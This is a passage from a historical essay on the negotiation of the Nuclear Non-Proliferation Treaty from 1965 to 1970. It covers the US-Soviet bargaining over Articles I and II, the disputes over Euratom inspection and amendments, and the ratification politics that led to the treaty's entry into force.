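Both sides began to cite the first principle in their exchanges. Rusk cited it to Dobrynin in December as a reason to agree on a text quickly, and in January 1966 Kosygin cited it in a letter to Johnson and demanded to know what NATO was planning. Johnson replied that proliferation occurred when a country without nuclear weapons acquired its own arsenal, or gained the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the "explicit concurrent decision" of a nuclear power. He would not sign anything that stopped allies from taking part in their own defence in other ways.

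The gap was narrowing by the summer. In June Dobrynin told William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that Moscow was not concerned about NATO's present arrangements or about fuller consultation. The Soviets were now asking whether another country could take possession of an American weapon and use it over American objections.

### The talks of autumn 1966

Rusk and Gromyko met in New York on 22 September 1966, during the General Assembly session. According to the Soviet account of their talks, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), Rusk complained about "theological rhetoric" around terms such as joint ownership, joint control and access. He then asked to keep one remark out of the official record, but the Soviet side wrote it down. He said the United States and NATO had their own reasons, independent of Soviet wishes, for never letting West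 Germany fire nuclear weapons.

The next day the Soviet delegation publicly accused the Western powers of leaving loopholes for West Germany, which angered the Americans. The two ministers nevertheless dined together at the Soviet mission on 24 September, with three versions of Article I in front of them. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the Americans were willing to ban transfers to non-nuclear states *through* an alliance, but Gromyko also wanted to ban transfers *to* an alliance. Using three teacups to illustrate, he argued that NATO's fifteen members formed a sixteenth body when they acted together, and that a treaty covering only the fifteen would allow the MLF.

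Foster answered that a ban on transfers to alliances would match American law but would be politically unwise to write down, presumably because it would advertise the end of the MLF and single out NATO. The third version avoided the problem by banning transfer "to any recipient whatsoever". Gromyko objected to this too, saying it might appear to stop a country from transferring weapons to itself.

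The ministers made more progress by deciding what to leave out of the treaty. Rusk said that once war broke out "all bets were off", and that the allies had to have a voice in any decision to go to war. Gromyko replied that these were political matters and that he was not raising consultation. He said the treaty should state what it prohibited rather than what it allowed. Rusk asked whether the three Polaris submarines the United States had assigned to NATO would violate it. Gromyko said he did not know, and that this was not the time to discuss existing arrangements.

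Three Americans and three Soviet diplomats spent the following week on the wording. The Soviet side gave up its ban on "participation" in nuclear arrangements, along with proposals against stationing weapons on allied territory and against passing on information about their use. It also gave up the word "access", which was difficult for the Americans to accept. Foster had told the ENDC in June that NATO allies did not store, transport or load American nuclear weapons, and officials in Washington had noted privately at the time that this was untrue. In return, the United States accepted wording that ruled out the MLF. The draft of 30 September prohibited transfer to non-nuclear states "either individually or collectively with other members of a military alliance".

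Johnson's advisers met at Camp David the next day and were not sure that this protected everything they needed. Alberque describes fairly smooth progress from there to a joint text, but Soviet records show at least one serious setback. *Reception of US Charge d'Affaires in the USSR* (Gromyko, 1966) records the foreign minister telling an American diplomat on 18 November that Washington's latest wording covered only transfers into national possession and omitted joint control. This omission reopened the old loophole. By December the two sides had agreed on the main text. They settled the matter with the phrase "any recipient whatsoever", which Gromyko had rejected over dinner. It ruled out giving weapons to NATO as a body without mentioning NATO.

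### What Articles I and II forbid

Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state promises "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever" nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, "directly, or indirectly". It also promises not to "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or receive help in making them.

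Article I bans the transfer of nuclear weapons to any recipient, so the United States may not give a warhead even to Britain. Its ban on assistance covers only non-nuclear-weapon states, which means the United States may still help Britain design one. The article covers nuclear explosives but not the means of delivering them, so the treaty does not stop a nuclear power from selling missiles or bombers to anyone.

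Neither article mentions stationing weapons abroad, consulting allies about them, or what happens in a war. The United States set out its understanding of these gaps in four written answers to its allies, and Foster handed a copy to his Soviet counterpart in Geneva on 28 April 1967:

- The treaty did not prohibit the transfer of delivery vehicles without warheads.
- It did not prohibit allies from consulting and planning together, so long as no transfer of weapons or control resulted.
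- It did not prohibit stationing American weapons on allied territory under American control. If the allies decided to go to war, the treaty "would no longer be controlling".
- It did not prevent a new federated European state from inheriting the nuclear status of one of its members, although nobody could transfer weapons to a looser European body.

American officials did not expect Moscow to endorse this list. They wanted "Soviet silence, or non-contradiction", because a public dispute would give West German and Italian opponents an excuse to reject the treaty. Alberque reports that the Soviets took the paper without comment and did not raise the subject again in the ENDC. Selezneva, drawing on a 1999 history by Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet drafters, writes that Moscow replied firmly that one-sided interpretations would not bind it, and that the Americans accepted this. Both accounts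 may be right, since a government can refuse in private to endorse an interpretation without contradicting it in public, but this makes the Soviet position closer to toleration than to agreement.

### The argument over nuclear sharing

These gaps protected NATO's practice of nuclear sharing, which works much like the dual-key arrangements of the 1950s. Allied pilots train without live warheads. They would receive the American bombs kept at their bases only if the president released them in a war.

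The Soviet Union complained little about NATO's nuclear sharing after 1970, while it kept many nuclear weapons on its own allies' territory, though under exclusively Soviet control. It withdrew them as the Cold War ended, and Russia then called for all nuclear weapons to be returned to their owners' territory. At a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference in 2014, and again at the conference in 2015, the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov accused NATO of breaking the treaty. He argued that sharing violated Articles I and II because servicemen from non-nuclear states trained to use nuclear weapons and helped plan for their use. By then relations between Russia and NATO were at their worst in decades, and the United States had recently accused Russia of breaking the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

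According to Selezneva's summary, NATO replies that nuclear sharing is older than the treaty, that the negotiators dealt with it fully and all the signatories accepted it, and that later arms-control treaties left it untouched. This is a good answer to Russia, because Dobrynin said in 1966 that Moscow had no concern about the existing arrangements, and Gromyko gave up the wording that would have banned them. Peacetime training is also consistent with the treaty's text, because a pilot who practises with a dummy bomb has received neither a nuclear weapon nor control over one.

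The reply is weaker against countries that took no part in the private talks. The American government put its four answers on the public record on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature. Newspapers had written about the NATO stocks for years, so governments could have known that the weapons were there. It is harder to show that they all accepted the American view of what would happen in wartime. The reply depends heavily on that view, because handing a live bomb to an allied pilot looks like a transfer, and nothing in Articles I and II suspends them in a war. Before the 2000 review conference, a group of non-nuclear states called the New Agenda Coalition pressed this point by proposing a statement that the treaty binds its parties "at all times and in all circumstances".

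Russia weakened its own case in March 2023, when President Vladimir Putin announced that it would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, a non-nuclear-weapon state that had given up its Soviet warheads in the 1990s. He said that Russia would keep control of the weapons, had already helped adapt ten Belarusian aircraft to carry them, and would train the crews. He also said that the United States had done the same with its allies for decades and that Russia would not be violating its non-proliferation obligations. NATO called the comparison misleading. Yet the arrangement he described, with Russian custody in peacetime and Belarusian crews trained to deliver the weapons, would be lawful under NATO's reading of Article I but not under the one Ulyanov put forward in 2015.

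## The bargain with states that had no nuclear weapons, 1967–1968

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical draft treaties to the ENDC, which they jointly chaired. The articles against transferring and making nuclear weapons were already in their final form, but the draft offered states without nuclear weapons little in return. Article III, on inspection, had a heading but no text, because the two governments disagreed about who should inspect Western Europe. No article dealt with disarmament. The treaty would last indefinitely, with a single conference after five years to review how it was working.

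The treaty would let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and bar the other signatories from acquiring any. Governments without nuclear weapons could refuse to sign until the terms improved. Over the next nine months America's allies bargained mainly over inspection. The non-aligned countries wanted help with nuclear energy, a promise of disarmament and some protection against nuclear attack.

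### The quarrel over Article III

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957. Euratom had its own inspectors and legally owned all the fissile material for peaceful use in its member countries. A declassified American history of the talks, released by the U.S. Department of State (2018), mentions four Euratom plants that even host-country officials could not inspect without Euratom's consent.

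The Soviet Union was at first willing to do without inspection. Once it agreed to an inspection article, it insisted that the IAEA inspect the Euratom countries like everyone else. All six belonged to NATO, and Soviet negotiators called Euratom's checks "self-inspection".

Euratom's five non-nuclear members objected to IAEA inspectors for several reasons. France had the bomb and was not going to sign the treaty, so the IAEA would not inspect it. If the IAEA displaced Euratom, France might escape Euratom's controls as well. Roberto Gaja, a senior official in the Italian foreign ministry, warned that nuclear investment would then move to France. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, complained to Rusk that his country faced "double controls" on its civil industry while the nuclear powers faced none. West Germany also wanted inspectors to follow nuclear material rather than examine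 whole plants, and Japanese industry largely agreed.

American officials doubted that investors would move to France, and Gaja offered little evidence that they would. The complaint about unequal treatment was much harder to answer, because the draft imposed inspections only on countries that had promised not to make weapons.

On 1 September the Soviet representative in Geneva, Alexei Roshchin, offered a compromise. His text did not name Euratom, but it let states make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which both sides understood to mean that Euratom could negotiate for its members. Talks with the IAEA would have to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreements would have to take effect within another 18 months. The West Germans and Italians called this a "guillotine" because they feared that IAEA inspection would apply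 automatically if the talks failed.

In October the five governments agreed on what they needed:

1. Safeguards should apply to nuclear material and not to facilities.
2. Euratom and the IAEA should make an agreement before any inspection under the treaty began in Euratom's non-nuclear countries.
3. The IAEA should verify Euratom's safeguards rather than replace them.
4. Supplies of nuclear fuel should continue until the two bodies reached agreement.
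5. Nothing in Article III, such as a deadline, should weaken Euratom's bargaining position.

On 2 November, Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), gave Roshchin a new draft that partly met these demands. The Soviet text had required states to accept "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards". Under Fisher's draft, the safeguards would be those "set forth in an agreement" that states still had to negotiate with the IAEA. The IAEA would still have to approve whatever Euratom proposed, but Euratom could claim that it had not simply submitted to the IAEA's system.

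The Soviets accepted everything except the first sentence. Roshchin suggested changing its word order so that the safeguards, and not just the agreement, had to be in accordance with the IAEA's system. The British thought the two sides differed by no more than a comma. But John Leddy, who headed European affairs at the State Department, believed that the new word order would force Euratom to accept the IAEA's system as it stood, and Rusk supported him. In Moscow, Gromyko told the American ambassador that the Euratom countries were trying to avoid "honest" verification and to blackmail the Soviet Union.

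The Soviet Union was in a weak position to complain, because it refused to let inspectors into its own civil plants. By contrast, President Johnson offered on 2 December to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except "those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The offers did little to limit weapons, since both countries would go on making them. But they meant that American and British nuclear companies would face the same inspectors as their German competitors, and Brandt welcomed this as a step towards equality.

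NATO was still deadlocked that month, and some State Department officials wanted to replace Article III with a general statement in favour of safeguards. One of them, Deputy Assistant Secretary Farley, argued that the article added only "marginal additional assurance", because it covered declared plants and would not catch a secret programme, and because a state that wanted the bomb could always leave the treaty. ACDA answered that countries needed to know that their rivals were keeping their promises. Egypt, for example, would go on suspecting Israel if nobody inspected Israeli plants. Farley was right about secret programmes, as Iraq showed in 1991. But without inspections the treaty would have depended entirely on trust, and inspecting declared plants made it harder for a country to use its civil industry for weapons.

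The deadlock ended in January 1968. Roshchin said that Moscow would accept the November draft if the United States formally stated that the resulting safeguards could not be anything other than IAEA safeguards. Washington would not use that phrase, but offered to say that any agreement must enable the IAEA to give assurance that nobody was diverting material. The Soviet government accepted on the morning of 18 January, and the two countries submitted a complete draft that afternoon.

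American analysts thought Moscow gave way because delay was giving other countries time to organize. A conference of non-nuclear states was due to meet in August and might have produced its own demands. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of American documents with commentary, contains some Soviet evidence for this view. In December, the diplomat Yuli Vorontsov told an American official that the non-nuclear countries were combining against both Washington and Moscow, and that only a month or two remained to reach agreement.

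The formula worked because it left the hardest question, how many inspectors the IAEA would send and where, for Euratom and the IAEA to negotiate later. Fisher told the ENDC that the IAEA should use existing records and safeguards, so long as it could satisfy itself that no material was going to weapons. The five countries could also delay ratifying the treaty until they had an agreement they liked.

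Article III also restricts exports by all parties, including the nuclear powers. They may not supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce fissile material, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material involved. But the article requires safeguards only on "peaceful nuclear activities", so they don't cover non-explosive military uses such as submarine fuel.

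### Mexico's amendments

Moscow had refused to submit any other changes until the two sides settled Article III. Most of the pending changes came from Mexico, whose head of delegation, Jorge Castañeda, had proposed a set of amendments in September 1967. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) traces the disarmament article to non-nuclear states' fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

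The American and Soviet negotiators revised Mexico's proposals during the autumn and put them into the draft of January 1968. Other countries obtained further changes before the General Assembly voted in June:

| Subject | Draft of 24 August 1967 | Final text, June 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use (Article IV) | A right to develop nuclear energy and take part in exchanges of information | The same right, and a duty to help others with equipment, materials and information |
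| Peaceful explosions (Article V) | A statement of intent in the preamble | A promise to share the benefits with non-nuclear parties |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | Aims in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith |
| Amendments (Article VIII) | Binding on all parties once enough had ratified | Binding only on parties that ratify them |
| Review (Article VIII) | One conference after five years | Further conferences at five-year intervals if a majority asks |
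| Entry into force (Article IX) | Number of ratifications left blank | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others |
| Duration (Article X) | Unlimited | 25 years, after which a majority decides on extension |

### Peaceful use and peaceful explosions

Article IV had its origins in the treaty that Latin American countries signed at Tlatelolco in Mexico in February 1967 to keep their region free of nuclear weapons. The August draft had already taken from that treaty a right to develop nuclear energy "without discrimination". Mexico also wanted to oblige the advanced countries to help. Its proposed text, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *The Mexican Amendments*, gave parties in a position to do so "the duty to contribute, according to their ability". Under the final article, such parties "shall also co-operate in contributing" to nuclear energy elsewhere, especially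 in non-nuclear-weapon states.

This obligation specifies no quantities or prices. Italy asked for an assured supply of nuclear fuel and equipment but did not get one. Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, so it neither guarantees a right to them nor rules one out. The only limit it states is that a country's activities must be consistent with its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

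Engineers at the time hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. The United States promoted the idea but wanted to prevent other countries from building the devices. The U.S. Department of State called the technology "essentially indistinguishable" from that of weapons when it explained the August draft. It therefore proposed that nuclear powers carry out the explosions for others. Under Article V, the price of a device must be as low as possible and exclude the cost of research and development.

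Brazil wanted to make peaceful nuclear explosives itself rather than rely on a service from the nuclear states. It repeatedly tried to change Articles I and II to allow this. Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, said that either all nations should be free to make them or none should. His point about equality was fair, but Brazil's version would have let any country build and test a working bomb by declaring it a tool for excavation. The United States and the Soviet Union refused to reopen the question.

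Sweden had a different objection. It wanted to remove any mention of bilateral arrangements, because explosions arranged privately between two governments might disguise weapons tests. The United States kept bilateral arrangements as an option so that a customer would not have to wait for an international agreement. Britain wondered whether it could buy the service too. The United States privately said it could, but did not want to change an article it was presenting as a special benefit for countries without the bomb.

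### Article VI and the demand for concrete steps

Many states thought that if they promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, the nuclear powers should promise to disarm in return. Mexico was the first government to propose a separate article on disarmament. The most demanding alternative came from Amintore Fanfani, the Italian foreign minister, who suggested that non-nuclear states renounce nuclear weapons on the condition that the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament and on protection against nuclear attack. This would have penalized the nuclear powers for failing to keep their promise. Fisher saw Fanfani's idea as a competitor to the treaty, but he thought Italy might be looking for a way to drop the proposal.

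The January draft committed the parties to negotiate but listed no measures. Several governments tried to make it more specific. Brazil wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate a nuclear disarmament treaty as soon as possible and to pay the money saved into a UN fund for developing countries. India also asked for specific measures. Romania wanted a promise to bring about nuclear disarmament, not just to negotiate about it, and Spain wanted an obligation to destroy the weapons. The Americans and Soviets rejected all of these proposals.

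Sweden succeeded because it asked for less. On 8 February 1968 it proposed adding "at an early date" to the clause on ending the nuclear arms race and specifying nuclear disarmament. It also wanted the preamble to recall an earlier commitment to seek a complete ban on nuclear tests. Washington praised the "moderation and reasonableness" of these amendments, although support there for a complete test ban was falling. Moscow accepted them on 10 March.

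Mexico tried again in May, when the General Assembly debated the treaty. It wanted Article VI, the disarmament article, to call for negotiations on halting the "manufacture and perfection" of nuclear weapons. American officials replied that nobody could verify such a halt without "standing guard over every weapon". That overstated Mexico's request, which was for negotiations, not an immediate halt. Mexico won some changes to Articles IV and V that month, but Article VI stayed the same.

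Under the final Article VI, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The article sets no deadline and does not say what would count as bad faith. It binds all parties, though only the nuclear powers had nuclear weapons to give up. It still went further than the August draft, which had mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, because a preamble states aims and does not normally create duties.

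### Twenty-five years, reviews and withdrawal

The United States wanted a permanent treaty, but Italy and West Germany wanted one that would expire, since neither could predict how Europe would look in a generation. The Soviet Union proposed the compromise now in Article X, under which a conference would decide after 25 years, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

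An American draft would also have given each party a clear right to leave after that conference. The Soviets struck this out, and Fisher objected, correctly, that a country would then depend on the will of the majority or on the general withdrawal clause. A government that agreed to 25 years could find that the others had voted to bind it permanently. Italy later asked for a right to leave every 25 years but did not get it.

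Some leaders thought even the limited term was too long. John Gorton, the Australian prime minister, told Rusk in April 1968 that he objected to "giving up the nuclear option for a period as long as twenty-five years". The same month, Australian atomic energy officials told American visitors they were confident they could build a bomb at short notice.

Regular reviews were partly a substitute for a treaty of shorter duration, and partly a way to keep up pressure over disarmament. West Germany, Italy, Romania and Spain wanted a review conference to be held automatically every five years. The Soviet Union thought one conference was enough, but said it might consider more if the nuclear powers could veto them. The American diplomat Samuel De Palma replied that this would look like giving with one hand and taking away with the other. The Soviets then suggested requiring a two-thirds majority,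 but in March they accepted a Swedish proposal that a simple majority could call a conference. They also accepted a British amendment that allowed the conferences to examine the purposes in the preamble, including disarmament.

The withdrawal clause came from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and explain those events. Brazil and Romania wanted to weaken these conditions, and Romania wanted to remove the duty to give reasons. De Palma saw nothing unreasonable in letting the Council discuss the matter.

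A country that wants to leave judges its own reasons, and Article X gives the Council no power to refuse. The article also does not require a departing state to return the plants and material it obtained as a party. In a study of May 1968, Richard Rosecrance, a political scientist working for the State Department, warned that a country could legally stockpile fissile material and experiment with the conventional explosives that set off a bomb, reach what he called "nuclear pregnancy", and then withdraw. Three months would be a short warning if most of the work was already complete. But a treaty without an exit would probably have had fewer members. Rosecrance thought the best safeguard was for the United States to keep its political and military presence abroad.

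### Security Council resolution 255

Countries outside the two alliances also asked who would help them if a nuclear power attacked or threatened them. The American and Soviet governments kept the subject out of the treaty and worked instead on a Security Council resolution, with matching declarations from both governments and Britain.

When Washington sent its first draft to Geneva in October 1967, it told its negotiators that the text would create "no new security commitments". Under the draft, the nuclear powers would ask the Council to meet and urge it to help the victim, "neither necessarily including nor excluding military measures". A British diplomat, Sir Harold Beeley, asked Foster whether the aim was to suggest that military help was possible without promising it. Foster said that it was, and that he had told Congress the same.

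India wanted a statement that no nuclear aggressor would go unpunished, and the Soviets took up the demand. The Americans objected that the UN Charter contained nothing about punishment. Fisher asked whether a general who made a threatening speech would have to be punished. The United States proposed saying instead that aggressors were "warned accordingly".

A promise by the nuclear powers not to use their weapons against non-nuclear states would have been simpler, and both governments had a version of one:

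- The American version protected any non-nuclear party that was not taking part in an armed attack with a nuclear power's help.
- The Soviet version, which Kosygin had proposed in 1966, protected only countries with no nuclear weapons on their territory.

The difference mattered most for West Germany. The Soviet version would not have protected it, because American warheads were there. Vorontsov complained that the American version would stop the Soviet Union from using nuclear weapons against West Germany despite those warheads. Foster argued that any attack by a NATO or Warsaw Pact country could be presumed to have its nuclear ally's help. That presumption would have let each side decide for itself when the promise applied. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff also feared that any such promise would set a precedent for further restrictions. The two governments gave up on a common text.

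The Security Council adopted resolution 255 on 19 June 1968, a week after the General Assembly approved the treaty. The resolution recognizes that nuclear aggression against a non-nuclear state, or the threat of it, would require the Council to act immediately, and it welcomes the intention of certain states to assist a victim that is party to the treaty. It contains no promise not to use nuclear weapons. Council members already had a duty to respond to aggression under the Charter, and the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain could veto any action against itself, so the resolution gave little protection to a country that feared one of those three. It offered somewhat more against China, whose communist government did not yet hold the Chinese seat on the Council and so had no veto, although no state had promised to fight.

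### Why India refused

India had once been the leading advocate of security assurances, and the American drafters had India particularly in mind. By November 1967 India had lost interest. Brajesh Mishra, an Indian diplomat at the UN, said privately that events in the Middle East and Vietnam showed that no assurance had any real meaning in nuclear matters.

Late that year, the Canadian high commissioner, James George, warned Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, that Canada's parliament would probably demand a review of its economic aid and nuclear cooperation if India did not sign. According to an American report of their talk in the National Security Archive's collection, she replied that with China behind her and Pakistan "lurking on the sidelines" she had no alternative but to keep open the option of making nuclear weapons. Her foreign secretary said India would never give up any of its hard-won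 independence by signing.

In April 1968, Sarabhai told an American atomic energy official the terms on which he could support the treaty. Besides equal treatment on peaceful explosions, he wanted the superpowers to freeze their nuclear forces and give stronger guarantees against nuclear threats. He opposed an Indian explosives programme, so he may well have been sincere. But he did not decide Indian policy, and Gandhi's explanation suggests that a better Article VI would not have been enough. China had fought a border war with India in 1962 and now had the bomb. It was not going to join the treaty, so a superpower freeze would have done nothing about India's main problem. India's complaint that the treaty discriminated between states was genuine, but it also served a government that wanted to keep its choices open.

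American officials did not think the treaty should wait for India. Henry Owen, who ran policy planning at the State Department, predicted that India would demand a treaty lasting only five years and separate guarantees from both superpowers, and he advised accepting India's absence gracefully. That absence also kept Pakistan out, because Pakistan would not sign unless India did.

### The vote of 12 June 1968

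For the General Assembly debate that spring, American officials planned to keep India and other states close to a bomb from influencing the many members that had no prospect of building one. Those members had less to give up, and a treaty that stopped their neighbours would make them safer. In April, Brazil's foreign ministry seemed confident that it had enough votes to block the treaty, but in May the Brazilian foreign minister assured Rusk that Brazil would not campaign against it. That month, Rusk and the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, agreed to accept small amendments if they would win broader support, which helped Mexico get its last changes.

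On 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and asked for it to be opened for signature. France, Brazil and Argentina were among those that abstained. Japan voted in favour but had refused to co-sponsor the resolution, because its government did not want people at home to think it had stopped seeking better terms.

Voting for the resolution did not commit a government to sign the treaty. Israel also voted in favour, but its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, had recently told an American official that it would be a mistake to make clear to the Arabs that they faced no Israeli nuclear threat.

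## From signature to entry into force, 1968–1970

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the treaty for signature on 1 July 1968 at ceremonies in Washington, Moscow and London. More than 50 states signed that day, according to the National Security Archive, but India, Pakistan, West Germany, Japan, Italy, Mexico and Brazil did not. The treaty took effect 20 months later.

A government that signs a treaty shows that it means to join, but it takes on the obligations only when it ratifies, usually with its parliament's consent. It then deposits a document confirming ratification with a depositary, a government that keeps the treaty's originals. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), names the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as depositaries. The treaty would enter into force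 once those three and 40 other signatories had ratified.

The 40 ratifications could come from any signatories. If the rule had required ratification by the countries closest to a bomb, India alone could have blocked the treaty permanently. The drafters' rule was much easier to satisfy, but it allowed the treaty to take effect with all the difficult cases still outside it.

### A circle of waiting governments

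Seven weeks after the signing ceremonies, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The treaty's preamble recalls the duty of states not to use force against one another, so American critics could argue that Moscow had already shown its signature could not be trusted. On 17 September 1968 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee nevertheless voted 13 to 3, with 3 abstentions, to recommend approval. The full Senate did not vote until Richard Nixon had replaced Johnson as president.

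By late January 1969, 85 countries had signed the treaty, but only seven, including Britain, had ratified it. These figures come from an issues paper that Nixon's national security adviser circulated in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (Kissinger, 1969). Many signatories were waiting for the United States to ratify. But the Senate committee had urged the president to delay ratification until most of the countries closest to having a bomb had said they would join, and some of those countries were also waiting for the United States.

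Euratom, the European nuclear agency, made this worse. The United States had indicated that, before it ratified the treaty, it would take account of Euratom's talks with the IAEA on inspection. Those talks had not begun, because West Germany and Italy had not signed, and West Germany would not sign until the United States ratified.

### Nixon's support

The issues paper gave arguments both for ratifying the treaty and for dropping it. One argument for dropping it was that an independent nuclear force might be desirable in some countries, such as India or Japan, if it let the United States do less to defend them. The officials who reviewed the paper said they had searched widely for such objections and found the arguments in favour of the treaty stronger.

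Nixon decided to ratify, but with conditions, which Kissinger (1969) passed on to the government in February in *National Security Decision Memorandum 6*. American officials were not to press other nations to follow, "in particular the Federal Republic of Germany". They were to sound optimistic that others would join and make clear that the treaty created no new American commitments abroad. An earlier memorandum by Kissinger (1969), listing the actions from a National Security Council meeting on 29 January, had ruled out "arm twisting". It also recorded that Nixon wanted to move quickly on nuclear explosions for civil engineering and to know whether this would require amending the 1963 test-ban treaty.

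Johnson, by contrast, had used the signing ceremony to reaffirm American security guarantees, because West German officials feared that the NPT might outlast NATO and leave their country with neither American protection nor nuclear weapons of its own.

The Senate gave its consent on 13 March 1969 by 83 votes to 15. According to the Nixon Foundation's *President Nixon and Non-Proliferation* (2016), Senator Barry Goldwater had taken his objections to Nixon in person, speaking for conservatives who wanted a firmer policy toward Moscow. After the vote, Nixon could have ratified the treaty at once, but he waited eight months.

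His refusal to press Bonn probably did the treaty little harm, because the main obstacles in West Germany were domestic politics and a quarrel with Moscow. It may have mattered more for Israel, which the January paper had named as a country where selective pressure might be needed.

### West Germany and Japan

The Soviet government did press other countries. In October 1968 Japan's vice foreign minister told the American ambassador that the Soviets were putting "heavy pressure" on Tokyo to sign. Gromyko and the Soviet ambassador had warned the Japanese, including Prime Minister Eisaku Sato, that a Japanese bomb would be a serious security concern for Moscow. The Japanese replied that they had no intention of building one and would sign, and that only the timing was undecided.

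Soviet pressure worked less well on West Germany, where it was one reason for resistance to the treaty. Articles 53 and 107 of the UN Charter exempt certain measures against the defeated states of the Second World War from the Charter's usual limits on force, and Moscow claimed they gave it a right to intervene in West Germany. Franz Josef Strauss, by then finance minister, told Rusk in July 1968 that the treaty would strengthen this claim. Rusk answered that if West Germany stayed out, Western governments as well as the Soviets would suspect its intentions. Strauss's party belonged to the governing coalition, and the West German ambassador warned that the party might leave if the chancellor signed.

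Talks between Bonn and Moscow on the Charter articles in February and March 1969 settled little. In April the West German cabinet postponed its decision again. Hughes (1969), the State Department's head of intelligence, judged in *FRG* that domestic politics now outweighed foreign pressure and that West Germany was extremely unlikely to sign before the autumn election.

The election brought Willy Brandt, who favoured the treaty, to the chancellorship in October. His government still brought Washington a long list of requests, which the American embassy forwarded in *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*. Brandt's government wanted the United States to reject the Soviet claim publicly, keep supplying nuclear fuel if Euratom and the IAEA failed to agree in time, and back West Germany's bid for a permanent seat on the IAEA's Board. It also planned to tell its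 parliament that it would be free to take "necessary security measures" if NATO dissolved or shrank substantially.

West Germany signed on 28 November 1969 and attached a note stating its understanding that NATO "or an equivalent security system" would continue to protect it. *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), a page by IALANA, a lawyers' group opposed to nuclear arms, reproduces the note. In return, according to a US State Department cable, West Germany received an assurance that the UN Charter gave nobody a right to intervene there unilaterally by force.

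Brandt's promise to sign had already broken the deadlock. TIME's *Improving the Atmosphere* described most governments as waiting for the two superpowers, while the Americans waited for the Soviets and the Soviets waited for the West Germans. On 24 November, four days before West Germany signed, Nixon and the Soviet head of state, Nikolai Podgorny, signed their ratifications at almost the same hour. Only 22 countries had ratified by then, so roughly half the necessary ratifications came in the last three months before the treaty took effect.

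### Members and absentees on 5 March 1970

The two governments deposited their ratifications on 5 March 1970, and the treaty entered into force that day. Accounts differ on how many parties it had then. The Nixon Foundation counts 43, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which is the minimum the treaty required. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the philanthropic adviser Longview, gives 46 in the magazine Asterisk. The counts may differ because countries could deposit their papers in any of three capitals, and some did so on different dates.

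The first members included Ireland, Canada, Mexico, Sweden, Poland and East Germany. Iran, Iraq and Syria, three of the states later accused of breaking the treaty, were also members from the start.

China and France, the other two nuclear-weapon states, had not signed. Neither had India, Pakistan, Israel, South Africa, Brazil or Argentina. Kissinger's paper of January 1969 had listed 11 key countries that had yet to sign: those six, plus West Germany, Italy, Japan, Australia and Switzerland. The last five had signed by March 1970, but none of the 11 had ratified. The treaty did bind Sweden and Canada, the most important non-nuclear parties that had seriously considered building a bomb.

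Several governments signed just before the treaty took effect, including Japan and Australia in February 1970 and Indonesia on 2 March. They had a reason to hurry, because under Article IX, once the treaty was in force, a state that had not signed could join only by acceding, which would bind it immediately. A state that signed in time could support the treaty publicly and ratify it later, as Indonesia did in 1979.

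| Country | Signed | Became a party |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | February 1970 | January 1973 |
| West Germany | November 1969 | May 1975 |
| Italy | January 1969 | May 1975 |
| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 |
| South Africa | Did not sign | July 1991 |
| China | Did not sign | March 1992 |
| France | Did not sign | August 1992 |
| Argentina | Did not sign | February 1995 |
| Brazil | Did not sign | September 1998 |

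Australia ratified only after the Labor Party, which worried less about threats to the country, came to power. West Germany and Italy waited until Euratom had agreed on inspection terms with the IAEA, and then ratified together with the Benelux countries. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Membership* (2015) dates Belgium's ratification to 2 May 1975. Japan wanted terms no worse than Euratom's and ratified a year later.

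The treaty's cut-off date set different terms for the states that joined in the 1990s. France and China had tested before 1 January 1967, so they kept their weapons. South Africa had not, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, after dismantling the six bombs it had built. The treaty had 191 parties in May 2026, according to the Centre for International Law's *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

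### What the treaty left out

Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier", because of its missing members, weak verification and a disarmament duty with no timeline. The text also lacked several provisions one would expect in such a treaty, and the negotiators knew about most of the omissions.

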